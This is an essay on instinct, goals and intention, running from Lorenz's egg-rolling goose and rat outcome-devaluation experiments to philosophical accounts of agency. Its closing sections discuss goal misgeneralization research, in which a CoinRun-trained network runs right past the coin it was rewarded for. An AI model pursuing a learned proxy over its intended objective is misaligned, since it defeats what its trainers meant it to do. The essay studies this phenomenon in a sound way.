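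## The greylag goose's egg-rolling and whether instinct has goals

A frog may not be trying to do anything, even if its signal can be wrong about what is in front of it. *Instinct* is behaviour whose form an animal largely inherits rather than learns from the behaviour's results. It often looks purposeful in animals that show little sign of knowing what they are doing, which makes it hard to say what aiming at a goal requires.

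The best-known example is a greylag goose retrieving an egg from outside her nest. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her. An egg rolls unevenly, so it keeps slipping to one side, but small sideways movements of her bill bring it back into line. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen, two founders of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, analysed this in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). Lorenz also filmed it at Altenberg in Austria, between 1935 and 1937 according to Scholz (2021).

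### Two movements in one

If someone takes the egg away after the goose has begun to pull, she goes on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it. Lorenz (1978), in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung*, reports that the film showed no sideways movements in these empty pulls. The goose also makes none when she draws in a small cube, which doesn't slip on her bill. If a bundle of reeds lies at an angle across the egg's path and forces it off course, her bill follows the egg, and she tries to overtake it and steer it back. Lorenz concluded that the sideways movements are responses to touch, set off by the slipping of the egg.

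Egg-rolling combines two kinds of movement. Lorenz thought the pull was a routine that, once triggered, runs to its end, as a sneeze does. Ethologists later called such routines *fixed action patterns*. The sideways movements continually adjust to the egg's position. Lorenz called this kind of steering a *taxis*.

Lorenz was arguing against psychologists he called purposivists. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, explains that they thought we can understand behaviour only as directed at a goal, which stays the same while the animal's movements vary. Some of them assumed that the animal represents this goal. Lorenz thought a bird could build a nest without representing one. When she sees a twig, she grasps it. Holding it leads her to work it into the nest, and she is then ready to respond to the next twig. Many such steps produce the nest without the bird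 having a plan of it.

Lorenz's other main argument came from *vacuum activities*, in which an animal performs an instinctive movement without its usual object. A bird may go through the motions of catching an insect when there is no insect. Lorenz concluded that the usual goal of an instinctive movement can't explain the movement.

This conclusion is premature. Someone who presses a light switch during a power cut also does something that can't achieve its goal, and we explain this by saying that she wants light and falsely believes the power is on. The goose is more puzzling because she carries on after the egg has gone from under her bill, when we would expect her to have noticed.

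### Feedback and the thermostat

The sideways movements look more like attempts than the pull does, probably because they respond to how the egg is rolling. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed an account of purpose based on this kind of response.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 detects a difference of three degrees and turns on the heating. As the room warms, the difference shrinks, and when it reaches zero the heating goes off. If somebody opens a window, the difference grows and the heating comes on again. Engineers call this *negative feedback*, because the device measures the remaining distance from an end state and acts to reduce it. Behaviour that works this way is *feedback-directed*.

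Rosenblueth and his colleagues argued that purposeful behaviour in animals and machines needs feedback, because signals from the goal must guide the behaviour at some stage. They compared a target-seeking torpedo with a patient who has damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When the patient tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings too far one way and then the other until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects its errors fails in the same way. They also noted that a frog's tongue moves too fast for the frog to correct its aim by sight during the strike.

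This account removes one mystery about purpose, which is how a future result can affect what happens now. The heating turns on because the room is at 17 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, not because the room will be warm later.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the feedback account in 1950 that people often look for things that aren't there. A man can search his pockets for matches he left at home, and the missing matches send him no signals. Chisholm had a similar worry about thoughts of Santa Claus. A defender of the account can reply that a thermostat set to 20 degrees works even if no room is at that temperature, because it only has to compare a measurement with its setting. The man may likewise be comparing what he feels in his pocket with some inner standard. This seems right, but we then need to know what makes that standard one for matches. The feedback account was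 supposed to explain what it is to aim at something, and it now depends on a theory of content.

In Lorenz's test, the missing object was the goose's egg, and it turns out that feedback could explain even her empty pull. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration from 2014, asks the user to keep a cursor on a target with a mouse, and then breaks the connection between mouse and cursor. For a while, users go on making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target. So does a simulated control system. The goose may similarly be trying to keep the egg pressed against the back of her bill. In the simplest case, the strength of her pull would be

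*k* × (desired pressure − felt pressure),

where *k* is a constant. If the egg disappears, the felt pressure falls to zero, and the formula tells her to pull harder than before. Her sideways correction would depend in the same way on how far the egg has slipped. With no egg she feels no slipping, so she makes no correction. One kind of mechanism could thus produce both of Lorenz's results.

The demonstration compares people with a program and includes no geese, so it shows only that the empty pull doesn't prove Lorenz right. Changing the weight of the egg would be a more informative test, because the goose should adjust her pull to the resistance if she is using feedback, but not if she is running a fixed routine.

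A second objection to the feedback account is that it includes too much. A cup of tea cools to the temperature of the room and then stays there. If you warm it up a little, it cools again. In the simplest case, its temperature obeys the equation

rate of change = *k* × (room temperature − tea temperature).

A cup of tea cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, but nobody thinks the tea is trying to cool down. A room whose heating and cooling are proportional to the difference between its temperature and the thermostat's setting obeys the same equation, with the setting in place of the room temperature.

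The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought the difference lay in whether the parts of the system could vary independently. A room can be cold while its heating is off, if the wiring is faulty. The thermostat's job is to make the heating depend on the temperature, and it can fail to do so. The tea has no separate part that has to respond to the difference in temperature, so nothing in it can fail. Nagel's test rules out the tea, but it doesn't rule out the foxes and rabbits in a wood. Their numbers can also vary independently and may push each other back towards a balance, yet no one would call that balance the wood's goal. A goal seems to require a reason why the mechanism is there. We install thermostats because they keep rooms warm, and geese steer eggs because steering kept ancestral eggs in the nest, so the steering has a selected function.

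### Persistence and flexible means

Philosophers who hoped to recognise goals from behaviour alone usually looked for persistence and flexible means. *Persistence* means that the system keeps going despite disturbances until it gets a certain result, and tries again if it loses that result. *Flexible means*, or plasticity, is the ability to reach the same result in different ways as circumstances require.

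The goose's sideways corrections have both to some extent. They continue for as long as the egg keeps slipping, and they go left or right as needed. The whole performance is persistent too. If the egg slips away, the goose returns to the nest and then repeats the entire movement, according to *Konrad Lorenz*, a page from an online psychology textbook. But she does it the same way each time. Brigandt describes Lorenz's early test for an instinct as whether the animal always performs the movement the same way, even when another way might serve it better.

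Flexible behaviour can also come from fairly simple mechanisms. Lorenz describes a fish that sees a worm through a finely branched water plant that it can't swim through. Even the stupidest carp, he says, will swim round the plant. The carp is drawn towards the worm and avoids touching the plant, and together these tendencies take it round the side without its needing to plan a route.

Lorenz says that many open-water fish judge where things are only from how the view shifts as they swim. Such a fish can stop in front of an obstacle, forget about it, and notice it again only when it starts to move. A stickleback does better. It looks around while still and then darts off in an unobstructed direction, so it must briefly remember where the obstacles are. Flexibility evidently comes in degrees, and it would be arbitrary to pick a point on this scale at which goals begin.

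Even if the goose has a goal, it isn't obvious what the goal is. A thermostat keeps its own sensor at 20 degrees, so if you put a lamp under it, the sensor will stay warm while the room gets cold. The goose's feedback likewise keeps whatever is under her bill centred, whether it is an egg or the cube she rolled in. But geese have this mechanism because it gets eggs back into nests, so her goal could be either to centre an object or to retrieve an egg. Neander and Millikan disagreed about the content of the frog's signal for much the same reason. Here too we may not need to choose, as long as we say whether we are explaining what the feedback regulates or why geese have it.

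### Fabre's digger wasp

A goose pulls at nothing for only a few seconds, but in a much-repeated story, a digger wasp can be made to repeat a pointless action for as long as the experimenter likes. World Wide Words' *Sphexish* describes how the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her grubs, leaves it at the entrance, and goes inside to check the burrow before coming out to drag the cricket in. While she was inside, a naturalist moved the cricket a little way off. She came out, found it and brought it back to the entrance, but then went in to check the burrow again. He moved the cricket again, and she repeated the whole sequence.

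The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had made one wasp inspect her burrow about forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous a century later. An observer would probably think the wasp careful after one inspection, but after forty might conclude that she never had any idea what she was doing.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) re-examined the observations and found that they had never clearly supported this conclusion. The wasps don't normally repeat the routine endlessly. Fabre himself repeated the experiment on another colony, whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Other biologists, including Tinbergen and Gerard Baerends, followed up his work, and the latest experimental study that Keijzer could find dates from 1985. Later retellings generally left out the wasps that stopped repeating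 the routine.

Even the wasp that kept going may not have been as mindless as the story suggests. Someone had just disturbed the ground near her burrow, and another look inside takes little time. Doing this forty times without trying another way is still a poor performance. But retrieving a lost cricket each time shows persistence, and a wasp that eventually skips the inspection has changed her means. The story doesn't show that the wasps have goals, but it isn't good evidence that they lack them either.

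### The cuckoo's reason

The newly hatched cuckoo that rolls other eggs out of the nest raises a different problem. There is a good reason for this behavior, since the chick will have no rivals for food, but we can hardly suppose the chick has thought of this.

Dennett calls a reason of this sort a "free-floating rationale". It explains why cuckoo chicks clear the nest, since chicks that did so left more descendants, but nobody ever had to think of it. A reason the animal *has*, by contrast, must be something in the animal that guides its behavior. If the chick tipped the eggs out in order to get more food, we would expect it to behave differently if it had reason to think that food was unlimited. If it merely responds to the touch of an egg, the amount of food makes no difference.

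In *The Companion in the Bird's World* (1937), Lorenz complained that confusing the survival value of an instinctive act with the animal's purpose had done serious harm. His tame jackdaws showed him how much the two could differ. They attacked him furiously whenever he held one of them in his hand, which looked like an attempt to rescue a friend. But when he walked past them carrying a wet black bathing suit, they attacked him in the same way. He found that they would attack any living creature that carried something black, glistening and dangling, even one another over nesting material of that description.

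Jackdaws easily recognise individual members of their flock, so the birds could tell a flock member from a bathing suit, but their attack didn't depend on that ability. Lorenz thought this was typical, and that an animal can carry out a series of instinctive acts on one object without being aware that it is the same object throughout. A tick, for example, will try to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and is at about 37 degrees. In natural conditions, nearly everything with both properties is a suitable host, so the tick doesn't need a concept of a host.

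An unused reflex can stay idle indefinitely, but an animal that hasn't had a chance to perform an instinctive act will go looking for one. Lorenz thought that this search is purposive and that its purpose is to perform the act. On his view, a hungry bird hunting for insects wants a chance to catch them. It isn't seeking nourishment, though nourishment explains why birds hunt insects.

The suggestion is useful because it allows an animal to have a purpose that differs from its genes' "interests" without an elaborate idea of what it is doing. It is also hard to test, because the bird would search in the same way if it wanted food. Researchers would have to check whether a full stomach stopped the search even when the bird had caught nothing.

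### Directed at things, but neither true nor false

If the goose doesn't think about eggs and nests, it may be a mistake to attribute any content to her states. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that simple minds are directed at things in the world without representing them as being any particular way. They call this directedness *Ur-intentionality*. Mann and Pain (2021) describe this view and argue against it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*.

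Hutto and Myin accept most of the teleosemantic account of instinct. They agree that selection has given animals inner states that respond to certain things and guide behaviour towards them, and that these states can fail to do their job. But they don't think it follows that the states can be true or false. Suppose you are backing a car into a narrow space and a friend calls "Left!" Her call may be unhelpful, but it can't be false in the way that "There's a wall on your right" could be. On their view, the signal that moves the goose's bill to the left can work like "Left!" without also describing the goose's surroundings. They think that only creatures with social practices have states with truth conditions, because such states depend on those practices.

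Their case against teleosemantics, as Mann and Pain reconstruct it, is that the theory fails to explain two things it must explain: how a state can be true or false, and how two states can present the same thing in different ways, as "Jones" and "the Mad Strangler" do.

Mann and Pain think Millikan's theory meets the first requirement. On that theory, selection has fitted a signal's producer and consumer to each other, and this settles which situation the signal is *supposed* to match. Mann and Pain think a truth condition need be nothing more than this. Critics often assume that the theory instead starts with a natural correlation, such as that between smoke and fire, and adds a function to it. Mann and Pain agree that a correlation with a function might not be enough, and that this objection may apply to Neander's and Dretske's theories. On Millikan's theory, a signal can also be true by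 accident. If the frog's visual system misfires when a fly happens to be in the right place, the signal is true and the frog gets its meal, both by luck. Mann and Pain complain that several critics say this isn't real truth without saying what else real truth would need.

Haugeland imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. A limitation in their visual system makes the birds also avoid a harmless kind with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes. Haugeland denied that they mistake the stripes for yellow, since every normal member of the species responds this way and nothing else about the birds picks out yellow as the target. On his view, a creature that really represented a colour would expect coloured things to behave consistently, and might check the colour in some other way. Mann and Pain answer that this kind of commitment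 might itself consist in having the right functions. Millikan could add that avoiding striped butterflies never benefited the birds, so on her theory they are mistaken about poison, whether or not they are mistaken about yellow.

Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics doesn't have to meet the second requirement. In their example, Fred doesn't know that Mark Twain and his neighbour Sam Clemens are the same man. He isn't much affected when he reads that Twain has died, but he is upset when he later hears that Clemens has died. Millikan's view is that the two beliefs have the same content, but Fred has two separate mental structures for keeping track of one man. Only the second belief is connected to what he knows about his neighbour.

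This is a reasonable account of Fred, but it doesn't tell us whether the goose's state is about an egg or about any smooth object of the right size. Those are different things, not two ways of presenting the same thing, because the cube is not an egg. To decide between them, we still have to choose between principles such as Millikan's and Neander's.

Mann and Pain also worry that the whole dispute may be verbal. Both sides agree that the frog's signal has a function, that it can fail, and that its failure explains the frog's failure, but only one side calls the signal false when it fails.

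The goose's sense that the egg is slipping to the left has one known use, which is to move her bill, so we lose nothing by treating it as an instruction. Some animals may have states with more than one use. Suppose an animal could use the same state to fetch an egg when it was brooding and to find a meal when it was hungry. The state couldn't be an instruction to do either, because what the animal did would depend on what it wanted. It would be more natural to treat the state as information about where the egg was, which could be false. Hutto and Myin's description therefore fits the goose's bill movements quite well, and better than it fits a stickleback that remembers where the gaps are.

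### What an intention would add

When Maria decides to take an umbrella, she commits herself to bringing something about. The goose has some of what this requires. A particular result counts as success for her egg-rolling, and would even if no biologist had ever watched a goose. She keeps at it and corrects some of her errors. If Lorenz was right about searching, instinct also gives animals things to want, which they can look for in flexible ways.

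The goose doesn't seem to have a goal that exists apart from the movement. Lorenz describes a film of a young orang-utan in a room with a banana hanging from the ceiling and a box in a far corner. The orang-utan looked at both, had a tantrum and turned its back. After scratching itself for a while, it looked at the banana again, then at the floor directly underneath, then at the box. It somersaulted over to the box, pushed it under the banana within seconds and got the fruit.

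Lorenz considered this thinking, which he described as acting in an imagined space before acting in the real one. A single film can't establish that, and he mentions that the animal already knew from earlier tests that the objects in the room could be useful. But the orang-utan apparently wanted the banana before it knew how to get it, and it moved the box to get the banana. Nothing in the descriptions of the goose suggests that she wants the egg back in the nest before she starts to reach for it, or that she could look for another way to retrieve it if using her bill failed.

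If the rain stops before Maria goes out, she will probably change her mind about taking the umbrella. To test whether an animal's action depends on its goal in this way, an experimenter would have to make the result worthless to the animal and see whether it still acted.

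## A rat and a trained game-player tested for acting on a goal

A hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray. She may be pressing to get the pellet, or earlier pellets may have left her with a habit of pressing whenever she sees the lever, even if she expects nothing to come of it. As long as the pellets are worth eating, she will behave the same way in either case. An experimenter can tell the difference by making the pellets disgusting to her and seeing whether she still presses. Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*.

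Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this with hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The two foods came on different days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Adams and Dickinson did this by letting the rats eat the food and injecting them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, the rats ate less of that food.

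The rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the food it used to deliver pressed less than the control group. If the lever had still delivered food, even a rat that pressed purely from habit would soon have stopped, because each press would have brought something she disliked. Illness alone can't explain the result either, because both groups had been ill and further tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong.

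The rats had learned at one time that pressing the lever brings a certain food and at another that this food is now horrible, and they seem to have combined the two. No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food she disliked. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on knowing what it brings about and on currently wanting that result. A thermostat responds to feedback but isn't goal-directed in this sense.

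Lever-pressing doesn't always pass the test. In 1982, Adams reported that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Other experimenters have found a similar effect of long training in human adults. But Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported contrary results in the 1980s. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with training when rats got food after a certain number of presses.

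Dickinson suggests that these results differ because a rat that presses at a high, steady rate almost never finds out what happens when she doesn't press. She gradually loses her evidence that the food depends on pressing. On a schedule where faster pressing earns more food, she keeps getting that evidence. If he is right, a rat can press the same lever for the sake of the food one week and out of habit a month later, so we should ask whether a particular action has a goal, as well as whether rats have goals.

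### Belief and desire

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's action intentional:

- *The belief criterion.* The animal acts as it does because it believes that the action will bring about a certain result.
- *The desire criterion.* The animal acts as it does because it wants that result.

Devaluation tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, an experimenter has to change what the action causes and see whether the animal adjusts.

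The criteria come as a pair because neither state explains an action without the other. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A deer that walks towards a lake may want water and think the lake is the nearest source, or it may want to get away from a wolf and think the wolf is behind it. Adams and Dickinson's design avoids much of this difficulty because both groups of rats had the same experience of the lever. They presumably had the same beliefs about it and differed only in their attitudes to the food.

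Some behaviour that looks intentional fails the belief criterion. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food dish moved away from them twice as fast as they walked towards it, and came towards them twice as fast as they walked away. A chick had to walk away from the food to reach it, but the chicks mostly kept chasing it. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's approach, and preferred to settle such questions by looking at how the behaviour evolved. A chick that has always reached things by walking towards them may be acting reasonably when it tries to do so again.

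Heyes and Dickinson replied in *Folk psychology won't go away* (1995) that they had never thought a single experiment could settle the matter, but that the evolutionary approach protects claims about animals' beliefs from any evidence against them. They also presented data on arrangements of this kind, where an animal gets food only by withdrawing. The food it has just earned by withdrawing makes it approach again. An animal that understood what its actions did would learn to keep withdrawing, so this is a good answer to the suggestion that the chick is being reasonable.

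Another objection is that the criteria are too generous. If pressing reminds the rat of the pellet, and the pellet reminds her of feeling sick, that could be enough to stop her pressing. But being reminded of one thing by another isn't the same as having a belief. The word "salt" makes most English speakers think of pepper, but that association isn't a belief about either. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) say that theories built from such associations can account for decisions that we usually explain by beliefs and desires. In some of these theories, thinking of a goal brings to mind the action that achieved it before, and in others, thinking of a possible action brings to mind its result.

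Whether this undermines the criteria depends on how the association works. The rat's association between pressing and food leads her to press only if she wants the food. This makes it more like information about what the lever does than a mere instruction, which is what the goose's sense that her egg is slipping may be. The information becomes false when the experimenter disconnects the food supply. That seems close enough to a belief to explain what the rat does, even if it is much simpler than a person's belief that the lever works.

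The test doesn't show whether the rat wants the pellet, its sweetness or relief from hunger. Later experiments narrowed this down by rewarding different actions with drinks that differed only in a minor flavour. When the experimenters made one flavour unpleasant, thirsty rats did less of the action that had produced it. They must therefore have expected that flavour, not just something to drink.

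### Learning what to want

If you fall ill a few hours after eating oysters for the first time, you may still think of them as delicious until you are served them again. Rats seem to be similar. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and were then made ill by an injection. When the rats next had access to the lever, only those that had tasted the sugar again in the meantime pressed less. If the illness had simply taught them that sugar is a sign of sickness, the others should have pressed less too. The illness had made the taste unpleasant, but the rats had to experience this before it affected what they were willing to work for.

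Psychologists call this process *incentive learning*, and it also applies to hunger. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten, then tested them when they were hungry. Hunger made no detectable difference to how much they pressed unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

These findings complicate the idea that bodily needs come with goals. Papineau held that hunger is a desire for food because selection favoured it for getting food. This could still be true of hunger in general, but it doesn't explain why a hungry rat wants a particular food enough to press a lever for it. She apparently has to learn that the food is good when she is hungry. This makes Lorenz's claim that a hungry bird wants the chance to hunt rather than nourishment seem a little more plausible, because an animal's goal can arise from a need without being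 to satisfy that need.

Rescorla cast doubt on whether incentive learning is always necessary. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they had consumed one of the rewards. When given a choice between the lever and the chain, the rats did less of whichever action had earned that reward, although they hadn't tasted it since becoming ill.

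Balleine and his colleagues noticed that their own rats had pressed the lever and then pushed open a flap to reach the reward, whereas Rescorla's had no flap to push. Perhaps only actions earlier in the sequence depend on incentive learning. To test this, they trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, eight rats had the injection immediately. The other eight had it six hours later, when it wouldn't put them off the sugar.

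In the sugar session, the two groups had performed the first action at similar rates, 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute. The rates for the second action were also similar, at 6.9 and 6.5. The next day the rats had the lever and chain for half an hour but no sugar. Those that had been ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less often than the others, but performed the first no less often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and had no additional effect on the second.

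Balleine and his colleagues conclude that a simpler process, like the one that makes Pavlov's dogs salivate at a bell, influences the action closest to the reward. The groups of rats were small, but the result should make us careful about the desire criterion. An animal that stops doing something after its usual reward has become unpleasant may have stopped because it no longer likes the sights and smells that go with the reward, not because it has considered what the action would achieve.

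### Two programs at the lever

A fairly simple program can also pass the devaluation test. Suppose two programs each control a robot that can press a lever or groom itself. Pressing gives a pellet worth 10, and grooming is always worth 1. Both programs use *reinforcement learning*, adjusting their behaviour according to numerical rewards.

The first program stores one number for each action. After each press, it updates the number for pressing by the rule

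new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

After enough pellets this number settles at about 10, so the program presses. Researchers call this way of learning *model-free* because the program has no record of what pressing leads to. The second program is *model-based*. It records that pressing leads to a pellet and, separately, that a pellet is worth 10. Each time it has to choose, it works out the value of pressing from these two records.

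Now we give both robots pellets away from the lever and follow them with something bad, so that the pellets are worth −5.

| | Model-free program | Model-based program |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Pressing is worth 10 | Pressing leads to a pellet, which is worth 10 |
| After the pellets turn bad | Pressing is worth 10 | Pressing leads to a pellet, which is worth −5 |
| First choice in the test | Presses | Grooms |

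The model-free program hasn't pressed since the pellets turned bad, so its number for pressing is still 10. In a test without pellets, each press brings a reward of zero and lowers the number by a tenth, first to 9, then to 8.1. The number drops below 1 after twenty-two presses, and the program switches to grooming. A control robot that had learned to dislike some other food would also press twenty-two times, so the test would show no difference between the groups. If the test did include bad pellets, the number would drop below 1 after only nine presses, and someone might wrongly conclude that the program had been thinking about pellets.

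A rat early in training behaves like the model-based program, and a rat with a habit behaves like the model-free one. The two ways of choosing seem to depend partly on different areas of the brain, since damage to one region of the prefrontal cortex can leave a rat pressing the lever regardless of devaluation. The model-based program also has a parallel to incentive learning, because the value it assigns to pellets changes only when it receives one and records how good it was, much as a rat has to taste the sugar again.

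The desire criterion is still useful even though a program with a few lines of code can meet it, because the program has something that the goose seems to lack. It represents a result separately from the action that leads to it, and the value of that result determines whether it acts. If a second lever also gave pellets, the program could switch to it when the first one jammed, and it would abandon both when the pellets turned bad. That is a large part of what we mean by doing one thing for the sake of another.

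It is less clear that the program wants *pellets*, because we could relabel that entry in its records as "coin" without changing any calculation. The devaluation test checks whether an action depends on a result we have already identified, so it can't replace a theory of content.

### The game-player that ran past its coin

In the experiment with rats, the experimenters knew what the reward was and made it worthless. With a trained program, we can also move the reward and see what the program goes after. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

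When they put the coin in random places instead, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and his colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

This can be hard to see from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way on 100,000 levels reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline player reached it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The network kept moving to the right, past the coin, instead of seeking it out.

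During training, reaching the coin, moving right and reaching the wall happened together, so the rewards don't show which of them the network learned to pursue. Fodor made the same complaint about whether a frog is after flies or small dark things. But an experimenter can separate the network's possible goals. Langosco and his colleagues built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

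A second component of the system, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to train the component that chose the moves. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In the levels with the walk-through wall, the estimate was highest just before the character went through. So the component that chose the moves tended to go right, while the critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, and neither responded much to the coin. A system whose parts have learned different things may not have a single goal.

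Putting the coin somewhere random in just 2% of the training levels, however, made the network much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere. Even then, "coin" may be too specific a description of the network's goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line wasn't in the way.

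These experiments show what the networks' behaviour depends on, but not that it is goal-directed. Langosco and his colleagues test for this formally by comparing how likely a system's path would be if it were trying to reach a particular place with how likely the path would be if the system were following an arbitrary set of moves. In a simple grid, a player that went efficiently to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A player that got stuck when it started from a new square had a probability of about 0.07.

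This separates competent failures from incompetent ones, as intended. But a marble rolling down a straight groove also takes an efficient path to a particular place. By the standard we applied to the rat, the CoinRun network is acting out of habit. Its moves are based on the picture on the screen, and after training it has no record of rewards to use. If we changed the reward for reaching the end of the level to −10, the network would keep running there until we retrained it.

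### How training could supply a goal

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that such a network can still have a goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2022), he starts from Dretske's view that an agent's behaviour must come from learning, but thinks Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, learns to answer "panda" because some of its internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets those conditions, but it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything.

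AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, which compares each of its answers with the correct label. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next. A program that learns by reinforcement receives a reward, which may be zero, rather than the correct move, and its next situation depends partly on what it just did. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward later.

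Butlin explains how this happens in a common method called Q-learning. Suppose a program must pull a chain, which earns nothing, before it can press a lever for a pellet worth 10. Both actions start with a value of zero. After each action, the program compares the action's old value with

the reward it has just received + the value of the best action it can take next,

and moves the old value halfway towards this total. (Programs usually discount later rewards a little, but we can ignore this.) The first time through, pulling the chain earns nothing and leads to an action with a value of zero, so its value stays at zero. Pressing the lever earns 10, so its value rises to 5. The second time, pulling the chain leads to an action worth 5, so its own value rises to 2.5. After many rounds both values approach 10. The program comes to pull the chain because pulling it makes a later reward possible.

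Butlin says that an action chosen through this kind of process has instrumental value, and that an agent is a system whose learning is sensitive to such value. He accepts that selection and learning can both give a part a function, but a heart has a function without having goals. A goal belongs to a whole system that interacts with its surroundings over time and learns to favour sequences of actions that bring more reward. Like an organ, such a system can succeed or fail by a standard set by its history.

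Butlin's account doesn't require a program to predict the results of its actions, so a model-free program can have goals too. He says he isn't using "goal" in the sense that contrasts with habit. The disagreement about the CoinRun network is therefore partly about what "goal" means, since the network can have a goal in Butlin's sense even if it would fail the rat's test.

But on his account the network's goal ought to be the reward, because its actions were selected for producing reward. It therefore fails when it runs past the coin, and moving right is only the means it learned. Langosco and colleagues describe it as succeeding at something else. The two descriptions differ as Millikan's and Neander's descriptions of the frog did. "It moves right" is more useful for predicting what the network will do in a new level, but we have to mention the coin to explain why it moves at all.

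In Butlin's theory, whether a system is an agent depends partly on its history. Suppose we record the moves of a network that learned by reinforcement, and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. The two would play identically, but Butlin would count only the original as an agent, because its training, unlike the copy's, depended on what its moves led to.

This is harder to accept than the idea that content depends on history. The copy makes each move because a move like it once helped to win rewards, even if another network won them. A robot's copied memory of where to find water seemed to keep the original's function, and it would be odd if copying a network's memory preserved its goals but copying its moves did not, when the moves are the same. Butlin could reply that the copy's moves were selected for matching the original's, whatever those moves achieved.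 That is true, and it would matter if the original had made useless moves, because the copy would have learned those too.

### Defining an intention

Butlin's account concerns whether a system has goals at all. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to define which of an action's effects the agent intended. They imagine Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. He knew the fire would destroy the car, but that wasn't why he set it. Under a simplified version of their definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would become at least as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

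Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 20, so the fire gains him 80. If he could get the insurance without a fire, he would gain 100 and prefer that, so he intended to get the insurance. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain nothing by leaving the garage alone and would still prefer the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to have her friends think well of her, and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 40 to her and the donation costs 60, so giving gains her 60 overall. If she were guaranteed one benefit without donating, she would gain only 40 and would still do better to give, but any two would be worth 80 and would replace giving. The full definition therefore allows sets of outcomes, but only those in which every outcome is needed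 to replace giving. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so Alice intended all of them. She didn't intend to get the newsletter that comes with donating, because she doesn't care about it and so it belongs to no such set.

The agent's own beliefs determine what it intends. Ward and colleagues repeat an old example about Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and is so nervous that he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was and wasn't trying to hit anyone. A formal version of the definition compares expected utilities in the agent's model of the world, so an agent can intend only what it thinks it can affect.

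We usually can't inspect a machine's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a *behavioural* definition. A system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when we fix that outcome in advance. They prove that the two definitions agree for an ideal agent, one that always does the best thing however its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when that makes it strictly better off. The original CoinRun network kept running to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it didn't intend to get the coin. A network with more varied training changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

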